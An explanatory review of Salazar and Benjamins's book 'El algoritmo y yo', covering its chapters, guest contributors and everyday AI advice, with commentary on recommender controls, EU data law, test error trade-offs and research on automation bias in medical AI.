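# "El algoritmo y yo" by Idoia Salazar and Richard Benjamins: a guide to living with AI

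## What is "El algoritmo y yo", and who wrote it for whom?

*El algoritmo y yo: guía de convivencia entre seres humanos y artificiales* ("The Algorithm and I: A Guide to Coexistence between Human and Artificial Beings") is a popular book in Spanish about artificial intelligence (AI) in ordinary life. Its authors are Idoia Salazar, a journalist who teaches at CEU San Pablo University in Madrid, and Richard Benjamins, then chief AI and data strategist at the telecommunications company Telefónica. The book has one chapter for each day of the week, from Monday to Sunday, and each chapter ends with a page or two of practical advice.

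The university's research portal lists the book as Salazar García (2021), *El algoritmo y yo*, 368 pages, published on 23 September 2021. The entry omits Benjamins, probably because the portal tracks the university's own staff. The ISBN is 978-84-415-4435-2. The publisher, Anaya Multimedia, offers a free extract with the contents list, the list of contributors, the back cover and nine double pages (12–13, 66–67, 122–123, 146–147, 164–165, 244–245, 282–283, 296–297 and 342–343), about a twentieth of the book.

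The back cover suggests what kind of reader the publisher had in mind. It addresses that reader as *tú*, the familiar "you", and opens with questions about whether AI systems spy on us, whether we will have to learn to live with them or have an alternative, and what would make living with them harmonious and beneficial for humans. It then gives examples of AI that the reader has already met, in recommendations of songs, films, clothes and even a partner, and warns that people often follow these without noticing. Readers need no technical background. In a report from about the same time, IE University described such readers as the norm in Spain, saying that citizens in general, and legislators too, lacked "algorithmic awareness", a sense of where algorithms are used and what consequences they have.

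The book also has a second, smaller audience of professionals. Tuesday's advice has one part for citizens and a longer one for professionals, which includes guidance on the data that developers use to train a medical system.

### The AI of 2021

An algorithm is a series of steps that a computer follows. Salazar and Benjamins use the word more loosely, for almost any AI program that recommends or decides something. Many of these programs use machine learning, which means they pick up patterns from data, so a programmer doesn't have to write every rule.

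Salazar and Benjamins start with the example of the recommendation algorithm, software that predicts what a person will like and chooses what to show them. Their introduction covers three types. A content-based system looks for films or products similar to those the person has already chosen. A profile-based system uses information about the person. Collaborative filtering suggests what people with similar choices watched or bought.

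Recommenders of this kind and voice assistants such as Siri were the AI that most people used knowingly or half-knowingly in 2021. Other systems reached them indirectly. For example, a doctor might consult a diagnostic tool, or a newspaper might use a program to turn data into short reports. Salazar and Benjamins mention the *Los Angeles Times*, whose Quake bot publishes news of local earthquakes without human intervention, and the Associated Press, which found that automating routine reports gave its staff 20% more time for longer pieces.

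Readers in 2021 did not yet have a program that could write and converse on any subject. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, fourteen months after the book. In May of that year, Jot Down Kids published *Nos movemos hacia un futuro donde las máquinas serán capaces de generar* (2022), an interview with the Spanish science communicator Dot CSV. Its title still placed machines whose text nobody could tell from a person's in the future. The journalist Alfredo Urdaci, one of the book's guest contributors, had an inkling of such machines. He begins his essay on the news business by remarking that an AI could have written it, and offers the essay's mistakes as proof that a human did.

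### The authors and their observatory

Salazar came to AI from journalism, in which she has a doctorate. According to Fundación Pablo VI, a Catholic foundation in Madrid, she worked on research and development for the PRISA group's digital media, including European Union projects on the semantic web (ways of labelling online information so that machines can process its meaning). At CEU San Pablo she led a research group on the social impact of AI and robotics. In *La revolución de los robots*, an earlier work for the general public, she argued that machines might take over mechanical jobs and low-impact decisions, while humans and machines should continue to share harder decisions, such as those in health or law.

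Benjamins came from the technical and commercial side. He has a doctorate in cognitive science from the University of Amsterdam, co-founded an early AI company, iSOCO, in 1999, and was chief data officer at the insurer AXA. He too had practice in explaining AI. His author page on Telefónica's business blog, Think Big's *Richard Benjamins*, shows that he wrote a three-part series there in 2016 on the basics of AI, which began by observing that people often associated it only with chatbots such as Siri. He then worked at LUCA, Telefónica's new data unit, on external positioning and on the use of big data for social good. His position matters because the book discusses what people should share with companies, and he worked for a company with a large stake in the answer.

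Salazar and Benjamins addressed the public together through OdiseIA, the Spanish observatory of the social and ethical impact of AI. Fundación Pablo VI's *Nace OdiseIA, el primer observatorio del impacto social y ético* describes its launch on 17 September 2019 at the Google Campus as an independent, non-profit association in which companies, universities, public institutions and individuals would promote good use of AI. Its founders created it partly because they thought films, novels and poor information had left people uneasy about AI, and they wanted to guide its use as well as study its harms. When they presented their plans for 2020, only one of the 35 companies in the Ibex, Spain's main stock index, discussed ethics and AI in its annual report, according to Fundación Pablo VI's *El Estado no puede renunciar a regular la tecnología*.

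Salazar co-founded OdiseIA and was its president. Benjamins was also a co-founder and was its vice-president, a post that both Think Big and Telefónica's *Richard Benjamins* confirm. He has since become chief executive, according to World Economic Forum's *Richard Benjamins* and MWC Barcelona's *Richard Benjamins*, although the heading of the World Economic Forum page still says "Vice President". The same page says he left Telefónica in March 2024. Salazar has worked with the Spanish government on its testing scheme for AI regulation and on the design of its supervisory agency for algorithms, according to World Economic Forum's *Idoia Ana Salazar Garcia*. The two also run RAIght.ai, a company that works on responsible AI.

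Salazar and Benjamins both worked to make AI acceptable by making its use more careful, so neither wrote the book as an opponent of the industry or as a bystander.

### From Monday to Sunday

Monday, "An artificial companion", begins with personal assistants that know their user well and goes on to democracy, new kinds of job and automated journalism. One heading is about no longer needing a ouija board to talk to the dead.

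Tuesday is about health. Much of it centres on four cases: a virtual doctor who is always available, a more precise diagnosis, treatment in which patients are no longer just a number, and a prediction of when someone will die. Salazar and Benjamins then cover hospital management, rare diseases, depression and suicide. They also explain two terms that matter for any diagnostic tool. A false positive is an alarm about something that is not there, such as an infection in a healthy person, and a false negative is a failure to detect something that is there.

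On Wednesday the subject is education, including critical thinking, how an algorithm learns, and robots that help people overcome physical or intellectual barriers. Salazar and Benjamins are less enthusiastic in the text than the phrase "artificially perfect teachers" in the chapter title suggests. They accept that a humanoid robot holds a class's attention, but they attribute this to novelty and expect it to be confined to occasional moments. They think the human factor will stay very important.

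The Thursday chapter departs from the pattern of daily routines to cover ethics and regulation, and at 60 pages it is the longest. Salazar and Benjamins ask whether the robot is to blame when something goes wrong, set out seven challenges for the ethics of AI, and discuss war, concentrations of wealth and the European Commission's proposal for a law on AI. The Spanish word *responsabilidad* covers both responsibility, which is answering for a decision morally or professionally, and liability, which is the legal duty to pay for harm.

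The routine resumes on Friday with shopping, the shortest chapter at 32 pages. It covers personalised products, the effect of mood on purchases, and the duties of consumers and companies. It also reproduces two articles of Spain's Charter of Digital Rights, one on data protection and one on the right not to be located and profiled. Saturday is about travel in a very wide sense, including hotels with robot staff, business trips, forced displacement, traffic, space tourism and time travel. In a passage on climate, Salazar and Benjamins weigh AI's own emissions against the savings it makes possible. Sunday is about leisure, including video games, sport, music, painting, novels, television, synthetic influencers and sex robots.

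The week is a loose frame that mixes things that would have been familiar to a Spanish reader in 2021, such as film recommendations and online shopping, with forecasts. This fits the back cover's description of a routine that "will soon be yours".

### Notes, guides, an oath and a story

Salazar and Benjamins added several shorter pieces to the seven chapters. An introduction explains what to expect, and a "Note from the machine" follows on page 18. Each chapter ends with a "Guía rápida de convivencia", or quick coexistence guide. The Sunday chapter is followed by seven closing recommendations, a "Hippocratic oath for the good use of artificial intelligence" and a short story. The story has the same title as the book and is in two parts, "Sophie" and "Michael".

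The subtitle describes the whole book as a guide, and the title page spells *guía* as *GuIA*, a pun on IA, the Spanish abbreviation for AI. Judging by the page numbers in the contents list, the seven quick guides fill at most 13 pages in total, and the closing recommendations add two. Other parts, such as the introduction, also give advice, but most of the book is explanation, examples and opinion. Tuesday's is the only quick guide in the free extract.

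Only the title of the oath is known outside the printed book. The oath starts on page 344 and the story on page 346, so the oath is at most two pages long. It is modelled on the pledge that doctors traditionally make to use their skill for the good of the patient. Since the title refers to good *use*, Salazar and Benjamins may have meant the oath for people who apply AI as well as for those who build it, though this is a guess.

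### The guests

Thirty-eight named contributors wrote 39 pieces for the book, two of them by the physicist José Ignacio Latorre. Many are university professors or business people, and there are also doctors, diplomats, lawyers and journalists. Victoria Camps is an emeritus professor of moral and political philosophy, Víctor Maojo has doctorates in medicine and computing, and Ramón Blecua is an ambassador for mediation and intercultural dialogue. Esteban Granero, who writes in the Sunday chapter, played football for Real Madrid before he ran Olocip, which has two contributors in the book.

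Thursday has the most guest pieces, eight, which suggests that Salazar and Benjamins wanted specialists for law, war and international politics. Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, for example, belonged to a European Commission expert group on liability and new technologies. Gonzalo Génova of the Carlos III University of Madrid contributed "Tres leyes para gobernarlos a todos" ("Three laws to rule them all"), which the university lists at pages 203–208.

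The publisher advertises the guests as leading international experts, though most of them held posts in Spain, and at least eight of the 38 had an institutional tie to Salazar, Benjamins or both. Four are listed with OdiseIA posts: Javier Mendoza for health, Ángel Gómez de Ágreda for defence, Lorenzo Cotino for law and Daniel Sarasa for smart cities. A fifth, Jesús Avezuela, is listed as a lawyer of the Council of State but had sat on OdiseIA's board from the start. The rector of Salazar's university, one of its deans and a data scientist from Telefónica also wrote pieces. When these guests agree with Salazar and Benjamins, their agreement is weaker evidence than a stranger's would be, though the ties don't make their essays less competent.

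### The earlier book

Benjamins and Salazar had already tried much of this format in *El mito del algoritmo*. That book also has a note from the machine, 25 guest essays and a closing story, in which a superintelligence called Sybil, now supreme over humanity, recalls how it once tried to understand people. Three of the guests, Claudio Feijoo, Gómez de Ágreda and Avezuela, returned for the second book. *El mito del algoritmo* discusses COVID-19, so it dates from 2020 at the earliest, at most about a year and a half before *El algoritmo y yo*.

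*El mito del algoritmo* is organized differently, with eight chapters on fears and myths under titles such as "Lying machines", "Sacked by a robot" and "My girlfriend/boyfriend is a robot". In the first chapter, for example, Salazar and Benjamins describe a future in which machines dominate and humanity has lost control, identify this as a common fear, and then examine how well founded it is. They tentatively conclude that the myth is not necessarily false or impossible, but not necessarily true or plausible either.

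Salazar and Benjamins wrote about whether AI deserves its reputation in *El mito del algoritmo*, then turned to how a person should behave around it in *El algoritmo y yo*. The later book reuses some ideas from the earlier one. For example, "I can, but should I?", a heading in the earlier book's chapter on war, returns as the sixth of the later book's seven closing recommendations. *El mito del algoritmo* also has a glossary of several pages, while *El algoritmo y yo* ends with only references and an index.

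## What does the book tell people to do about everyday algorithms?

The book's practical advice starts in the introduction, which Anaya Multimedia includes in its free extract. Salazar and Benjamins spend two pages explaining how readers can "improve" the algorithms that recommend things to them. They then explain how to "educate" these algorithms, mostly by deciding what data to hand over.

### Three kinds of recommendation

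For a content-based system, which looks for things similar to past choices, Salazar and Benjamins suggest watching a lot of films you like at the start, which they say is easy. Some services also let users label films, which gives the system better categories.

For a profile-based system, Salazar and Benjamins recommend filling in the profile by hand, so that the system has to infer less. They also recommend making a habit of rating its suggestions, usually with one to five stars, because the system needs many ratings to learn what a person likes and dislikes.

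Salazar and Benjamins think users can do little about collaborative filtering, since it depends on what other people watched or bought. This seems slightly too pessimistic, because the system still starts from something the user chose, which they can change, for example by deleting a film from their viewing history if the service allows it. Many services also combine the three methods, so users can't easily tell which one produced a given suggestion.

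People seem to prefer telling a system what they don't want. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how users give feedback to recommenders, 21 participants said they used the "Not interested" button on posts, while only three said they picked topics of interest from a list. Some complained that platforms responded to the button slowly or poorly.

### Testing the controls

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested that complaint on TikTok. They ran automated accounts on simulated phones, with five runs for each of three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting). In every run, one account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the videos it found. It then scrolled through 200 videos in TikTok's personalised "For You" feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds.

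The feed adapted quickly. The cooking account got 89 cooking videos out of 200, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. The figures were 89 and 3 for sports betting, and 76 and 3 for fitness.

The researchers then copied each account's viewing history to several new accounts. Since the copies started out identical, any consistent difference between their later feeds had to come from how the accounts were used next. In a first trial, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them as "Not Interested". That last share was not significantly different from the share for an account with no history.

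In the last stage, some accounts resumed watching the topic while their copies kept skipping or marking it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when an account that resumed watching got significantly more videos on the topic than its copy.

| Topic | Runs in which "Not Interested" beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
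| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

This mostly supports the book's advice. Watching what you like does shape the feed, and giving an opinion usually works better than silently moving on. The relapses are harder to interpret. When an account watches cooking videos again, the system has a reason to show more of them, which is what a person whose interest had revived would want. But for someone trying to stay away from betting, a lapse could undo the earlier effort.

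Real users may also get different results, because the automated accounts had one interest each and never liked, shared or followed anything, and TikTok may have changed its system since. In an older experiment with volunteers, the Mozilla Foundation found that YouTube's controls had a measurable effect, but one too small to prevent unwanted recommendations. In Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026), Kaplan still recommends TikTok's button but warns that unwanted videos may keep dominating the feed. Users first have to find the button, which is in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

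### The provider owns the algorithm

Salazar and Benjamins remind readers that a recommender adapts to each person but belongs to the company that provides the service. This affects all the advice above, because the company decides which controls exist, where to put them and how long a user's choice lasts.

European law has limited that freedom since the book came out. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires very large online platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Profiling here means automatically analysing personal data, such as a person's past behaviour online, to work out what to show them. The alternative could be a feed that lists posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Readers can therefore leave the personalised system instead of training it, an option the book's introduction doesn't suggest.

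The duty to offer recommendations without profiling doesn't apply to every recommender in the book. It covers platforms that carry other people's content or offers, so a streaming service that shows only films it has licensed isn't covered. Large online shops can be, and the European Commission designated Amazon's store as a very large platform. In *Amazon EU Sarl* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), Amazon asked the judges to annul the whole decision, or at least the duty to offer recommendations without profiling.

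Even when users can turn off a profiled feed, their choice may not last. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how Facebook and Instagram went back to the profiled feed each time a user reopened the app or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta, which owns both apps. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep a Dutch user's choice in place and to make the option easy to find. The court held that having to choose repeatedly tires people out and infringes their autonomy.

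Meta made the changes in January 2026, although about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March. On appeal, it no longer contested the finding of a breach in those proceedings and argued mainly about urgency and deadlines. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). Meta then went to the Dutch Supreme Court, and Fabbri notes that the old design could return if Meta wins there.

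YouTube users give up more when they opt out. According to *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), which the association European Digital Rights (EDRi) filed with the Belgian regulator, users can get recommendations without profiling only if they switch off their YouTube History and lose their record of past viewing. The account setup screens don't mention this option. EDRi is a campaigning organisation and this is its side of the case, but it based the complaint on a step-by-step check of the website and apps in February 2026.

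Regulators have also begun to examine how personalised feeds affect people who never change the settings. In November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's recommender breaks the Digital Services Act because of its "rabbit hole effect", as it announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. Salazar and Benjamins had named tunnel vision and addiction as harms of social media in their Friday chapter. They asked there what companies should do when they discover such harms, and wrote that no company had given an explicit answer.

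Fabbri ends by asking how many people would use a feed without profiling if it were easy to find and stayed on, which nobody yet knows.

### Data and consent

Salazar and Benjamins write that, in theory, the more data people share with an algorithm, the better it will serve them. But they tell readers to decide which data they can share "comfortably", since whatever goes to the algorithm also goes to the company. They add that people find it easier to agree to the use of data they hand over knowingly, such as a name and address, than of data they generate just by using the service.

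That second kind of data can also be misleading. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommender that shows people the interests it has inferred about them and lets them reject the wrong ones. In 41% of rejections, the person had viewed something without being personally interested in it, and in another 29% the interest had been temporary. These percentages cover only rejected interests, so they don't measure how often the system was wrong overall. They suggest that "more data, better service" has exceptions, and that checking a profile is worth the trouble where a service allows it.

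The book's account of the law is less reliable. Salazar and Benjamins write that people must consent explicitly before a provider can use their personal data, unless the provider has a "legitimate interest". Article 6 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has six legal bases, and a company needs only one of them:

- the person has consented to one or more specific purposes;
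- the company needs the data for a contract with the person, or to prepare one at their request;
- the law obliges the company to process the data;
- someone's life or other vital interests depend on it;
- the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest or for official authority;
- the company or a third party has a legitimate interest that the person's own interests and rights do not override.

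Salazar and Benjamins mention only consent and legitimate interest, two of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. A reader who relied on them might think that a shop needs consent to use a customer's address for a delivery, when the contract is enough. They also make legitimate interest sound like a simple exemption, but the company has to weigh its interest against the person's, especially if that person is a child. Article 6 requires only consent, not the stricter "explicit consent" found in Article 9, which covers sensitive data such as health, religion and political opinions.

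Some of this is forgivable in two pages for beginners. But a sentence on Article 7, which lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires companies to make withdrawing as easy as consenting, would have helped readers more than the word "explicit". The Friday chapter is more accurate. It reproduces an article on data protection from Spain's Charter of Digital Rights that refers to the legal bases in the plural and lists people's rights to see, correct, move and delete their data.

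The GDPR may change. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position for amending it, but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other identifiers with codes.

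### Questions for the doctor

Tuesday's quick coexistence guide, on health, again puts consent first. Salazar and Benjamins tell citizens always to decide explicitly whether an AI system may use their data. As the guide points out, the GDPR gives health data special protection, but explicit consent is only one of ten grounds on which an organisation may process them. Another covers medical diagnosis and care by professionals bound to secrecy. A hospital may therefore not need to ask for consent, and the patient may never face the decision the guide describes.

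The next piece of advice is better. Patients shouldn't be afraid to question a system's conclusion, and should ask their doctor why the system reached it, whether or not they like the answer. But the doctor may not know, as the book acknowledges in the part for professionals, where it explains that people find it hard to understand deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind many diagnostic tools. Because these systems also make mistakes, Salazar and Benjamins want doctors and patients to be very careful about accepting an output as it stands. A patient could also ask how often the system is wrong for people of their age, sex and background, which a doctor can answer without knowing how the system works.

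Salazar and Benjamins then ask citizens to consider letting researchers use their anonymised data, so that future patients get better tools. They admit that this may look odd next to advice about guarding one's privacy, but they firmly support it and write that donating data can save lives. The weak point is anonymisation, because removing a name is often not enough to hide someone's identity, particularly if they have a rare disease and others might recognise them from their diagnosis, age and town. People can reasonably ask who will get their data and whether anyone could trace it back to them.

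Salazar and Benjamins warn professionals about bias. The data used to train a system should represent the people it will serve, or the system may treat groups unequally. They imagine records of psychological treatment with many more white patients than black ones. A system trained on these records could infer that white people need help and black people don't, and offer treatment accordingly.

Their example is good, but it contains a second problem that representative data would not solve. The records show who received treatment, but the system uses them to predict who needs it. If black patients had gone without care because they couldn't afford it or because doctors overlooked them, a system trained on even a perfect sample of the population would underestimate their need. The developers would have to find a better measure of need.

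### When more errors do less harm

The guide's most technical advice is about false positives and false negatives. Salazar and Benjamins explain that data scientists usually try to keep both low, as if they were equally bad. In their COVID-19 example, a false negative is worse because it leaves an infected person free to infect many others. A false positive needlessly confines a healthy person and their family, which is unpleasant but has no further consequences.

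The guide gives no numbers, so the ones below are invented. Suppose 10,000 people take a test and 500 of them are infected. The laboratory can run the test at two settings, A and B. Setting B is more sensitive, so it misses fewer infections but raises more false alarms.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people missed (of 500) | 50 | 10 |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged (of 9,500) | 95 | 475 |
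| Total errors | 145 | 485 |
| Harm if one missed case counts as 5 false alarms | 345 | 525 |
| Harm if one missed case counts as 20 false alarms | 1,095 | 675 |

Setting A makes fewer than a third as many errors as B, so it is the better choice if only the number of errors matters. If one false alarm does 1 unit of harm and one missed case does *k* units, the total harm is 50*k* + 95 for A and 10*k* + 475 for B. B does less harm when 40*k* is greater than 380, or *k* is greater than 9.5. So B is the better choice if missing an infected person is more than 9.5 times as bad as confining a healthy one.

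That seems plausible during an epidemic, since one missed case can lead to a long chain of infections. But the answer depends on how common the disease is. If only 100 of the 10,000 people were infected and both settings kept the same error rates, A would miss 10 people and wrongly flag 99, while B would miss 2 and wrongly flag 495. A missed case would then have to be more than 49.5 times as bad as a false alarm for B to be better. Salazar and Benjamins may also be too quick to say that the harm of a false positive is limited to staying home, because two weeks at home can cost someone their wages.

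The guide tells patients to question results, and the same figures give them a reason to. With 500 people infected, setting B flags 965 people, of whom 490 have the disease. Although the test finds 98% of infections, a person who tests positive has only about a 51% chance of being infected, so it would be sensible to ask for a second test.

### Where AI belongs

Salazar and Benjamins end the book with seven recommendations, which they say are only recommendations, and they leave the final decision to each reader. Three concern judgement and responsibility, and the other four concern the place AI should have in a person's life.

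The first and most practical piece of advice is that not everything has to involve AI, at home or at work. People should start with what they want to solve or improve, then ask whether they have enough data to do it with AI, because a solution without AI may be better. The question about data makes most sense for an organisation that would train its own system, while the advice to start from the problem is the useful part for someone choosing an app.

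The second recommendation is to reform education so that it combines traditional knowledge with creativity, critical thinking, communication and collaboration. Most readers can't reform a school system, but they can keep learning at any age and in any profession, as Salazar and Benjamins also urge.

In the fifth, they write that AI is not here to replace our relationships or professions, and that we should treat it as a complement to our limited abilities. They state the first point as fact, but then say it is up to people to guide algorithms that way or else promote a dystopian future, so it is more of a hope. José Ignacio Latorre, a guest contributor, expects something closer to replacement. In his essay in the Saturday chapter, he predicts that our best friend will be an algorithm that has learned to know us and will pamper us, and that friendly artificial voices will look after the elderly,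 though he still thinks human relationships will always be essential.

The seventh tells readers to be "humanly happy, not artificially perfect" and to let the world revolve around them, not the other way round. This is a warm ending, but an odd one for a book that begins with recommendation algorithms, which already arrange a small world around each user. The back cover warns about such a "completely personalised" world.

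## Who does the book hold responsible when an algorithm decides?

In the fourth of their closing recommendations, Salazar and Benjamins write that a suggestion from an AI algorithm is only an option. The person decides whether to follow it, so the final responsibility "will ALWAYS be yours (at least for now)". They apply this to professionals and private individuals alike, and want both to have enough training to judge easy and difficult situations for themselves.

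Recommendation 4 compares the person only with the algorithm. Salazar and Benjamins are right on that comparison, because software can't lose its licence or pay compensation, and blaming it usually lets somebody else off. But often that somebody is an organisation, such as the company that made the system, the hospital that bought it or the employer that told its staff to use it. Salazar and Benjamins discuss these organisations elsewhere but not in Recommendation 4, so a reader who turns straight to the recommendations gets a harsher position than theirs.

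Salazar and Benjamins say readers should assert their freedom, impose their own judgement and not get carried along, "unless you do it consciously". Someone who has found a navigation app reliable and chooses to follow it is therefore still taking their advice.

### Practising decisions

The third recommendation is to exercise the mind by making decisions. Salazar and Benjamins point out that our muscles are not what they were in the seventeenth century, because machines now do much of our physical work, and that phones now remember our numbers for us. If people also let AI decide for them too often, they may one day be very easy to dominate. The authors predict "gyms for the mind" as a remedy.

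There is some evidence that skills fade in this way. A 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarised by Medical Economics, points to a loss of proficiency among doctors who had worked with AI-assisted colonoscopy. It is much less certain that weaker skills lead to domination, and Salazar and Benjamins don't say who would dominate. Few people are worse off for having forgotten phone numbers. It would make more sense to keep practising the decisions in which a person may have to catch a machine's mistake, such as reading a scan, and to stop practising some of the others.

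Alfredo Urdaci applies a similar idea to journalism in his guest essay. He expects AI to do many of the tasks that journalists do now, but writes that the machines will need human supervision. His main reason is that the best journalism will always have a warmth and emotion that machines can't supply, which is a better argument for human writers than for human supervisors. Human oversight means that a person can understand, question, correct or stop what an AI system does, and this doesn't have to involve approving every story. With the *Los Angeles Times* earthquake bot, for example, an editor could set the rules in advance and correct errors afterwards.

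The sixth of the book's seven recommendations is that people who develop AI or bring it into an organisation should replace the statement "I can" with the question "Should I?". It is the only recommendation that mainly concerns these people. It includes no test for answering the question, so a developer who already believes in a project will probably say yes.

### Seven challenges

Benjamins and Salazar García (2020) had set out a fuller position a year earlier in *Towards a framework for understanding societal and ethical implications of Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed government white papers, magazine reports and academic articles, sorted the problems they found into seven challenges, and listed who should act on each. The table below shortens their list and includes one or two of their examples for each challenge.

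| Challenge | Example | Who should act, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted side effects | A lender's system relies on data that closely track race or religion | Companies check their data for bias; governments publish unbiased data and debate where AI must be explainable |
| Liability | Something goes wrong with a driverless car | Governments discuss liability for self-learning systems |
| Unknown consequences | Unemployment rises and tax income falls | Companies retrain staff; governments adapt education and assess a universal basic income |
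| Relations between people and robots | A robot becomes someone's boss or spouse | Governments study the possible relationships |
| Concentration of power and wealth | A few companies keep their data and AI to themselves | Governments look for ways to depend on them less |
| Intentional bad uses | Cyberattacks, terrorism, fake news | Governments strengthen cybersecurity |
| Weapons and war | Lethal autonomous weapons | Governments discuss how far to go |

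Ordinary users don't appear in the last column. This differs markedly from recommendation 4, but the 2020 paper is about what society should do, while the recommendations are for individual readers.

Benjamins and Salazar García write that, before AI, the user was liable for using a device incorrectly and the manufacturer was liable if the device failed. A system that keeps learning after it is sold complicates this, because it may do something its manufacturer did not foresee. Suppose a driverless car works properly when it leaves the factory and its owner follows the manual, but a year later it misreads a junction because of something it learned on the road. The owner did not misuse the car, and the manufacturer can say that the car worked when it was sold.

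The paper mentions a debate over whether the law should create a new legal person for such systems, an idea it describes as controversial. Salazar and Benjamins may have had this in mind when they added "at least for now" to recommendation 4, but they don't explain the phrase there.

The paper's first challenge also affects how much responsibility a user can fairly bear. Developers have to choose whether to reduce false positives, false negatives or both. According to the paper, in health, justice and transport this is a decision for specialists in the field or even politicians, not a technical one. A patient who receives a test result had no part in that choice and may not know that anyone made it.

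The Thursday chapter probably follows the paper closely. Anaya Multimedia's contents list gives the seven challenges in the same order, followed, as in the paper, by a heading on stakeholders and possible actions. The only real change is that "unknown consequences" has become "the future of work and social benefits". The headings for responsibility and the future of work both fall on page 182, so the passage on liability between them is less than a page long. The book gives the subject more room earlier in the chapter, under the heading "Is the robot to blame?", which includes an essay by Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, the guest expert on liability.

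### Companies between crime and charity

The 2020 paper recommends that companies regulate themselves, think about where they stand, and be clear about "how responsible they want to act and become". This is a mild demand, since it lets each company choose its own standard. The paper is stricter about safety-critical systems, which may need formal mathematical checks. It also proposes international committees to monitor AI, modelled on civil aviation.

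In the Friday chapter, Salazar and Benjamins place organisations on a scale according to what they do when they discover that a product causes harm. At one end is malicious use of AI, typically by criminal organisations, and at the other is AI for social good, typically by NGOs. Most companies fall somewhere in between.

The scale is easy to remember, but it mixes up motives and effects. A social media company can spread false news or foster addiction when it only wants to keep people on its app, a motive that is neither criminal nor charitable. The scale puts such a company somewhere in the middle, but doesn't show what it owes the people it has harmed.

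Salazar and Benjamins don't rely on conscience alone. They note the growing number of voluntary ethical codes, then tell readers that a new AI regulation is coming soon. The European Commission had proposed one in April 2021, five months before the book came out.

### When the machine is wrong

Recommendation 4 depends on people being able to tell when to overrule an algorithm. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reason to doubt it, gives some idea of how often they can.

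Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, recruited 623 people with no medical background. Each person decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They answered once with advice from an AI model and once without. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about ten and wrong about two.

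They also varied the form of the advice. Some participants saw only the model's verdict and its confidence. Others also got a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images, or a plain-language explanation from a large language model. The table shows how the advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Form of advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
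|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They helped overall because the AI was usually right. If *p* is the share of cases it gets right, the average change is 13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*), which falls below zero when *p* is less than about 0.61. With a model less accurate than that, the same explanations would make people worse at the task, assuming the two effects stayed the same size.

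These results count against recommendation 4 in two ways. Participants often failed to notice when the AI was wrong, which is when they most needed their own judgement. Their judgement was also worse than the AI's on average. Across all four groups, their accuracy rose from 69.7% without advice to 75.8% with it, but they would have scored 83.3% by copying the AI every time. A person who "imposes" a poor judgement on good advice will make more mistakes, even though they may be free.

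The same team gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the disease in a photograph. Wrong advice barely affected their accuracy. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, presents expertise as a firewall in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, its account of the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. That may be too generous, because the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without help, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. Better evidence for expertise comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and deferred to the AI more than the physicians did.

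Other experiments found that doctors do follow bad advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians written cases of hospital patients with breathing failure and asked how they would treat them. Their treatment decisions were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% when the AI showed them wrong predictions. The effect isn't always so large. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found automation bias in its purest form in about 7% of cases.

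### Patients and employees

Tuesday's advice to ask why a system reached its conclusion looks riskier after these results, at least if the patient asks the system itself. Fluent explanations misled lay people more than any other form of advice. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician checks an explanation against existing knowledge, while a non-expert may use it to form an opinion. The people who deferred most were also less accurate to begin with, at 65.8% compared with 72.5% for the rest, and telling them to trust themselves would not have made them better at recognising melanoma.

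The rule "decide first, then look" might help readers. It is more useful than "impose your judgement", and it would also give them the exercise that recommendation 3 asks for. When Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's answer before they had formed their own, more of them tended to defer to it. Among physicians who got written explanations, the share who deferred completely was 19 percentage points higher. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

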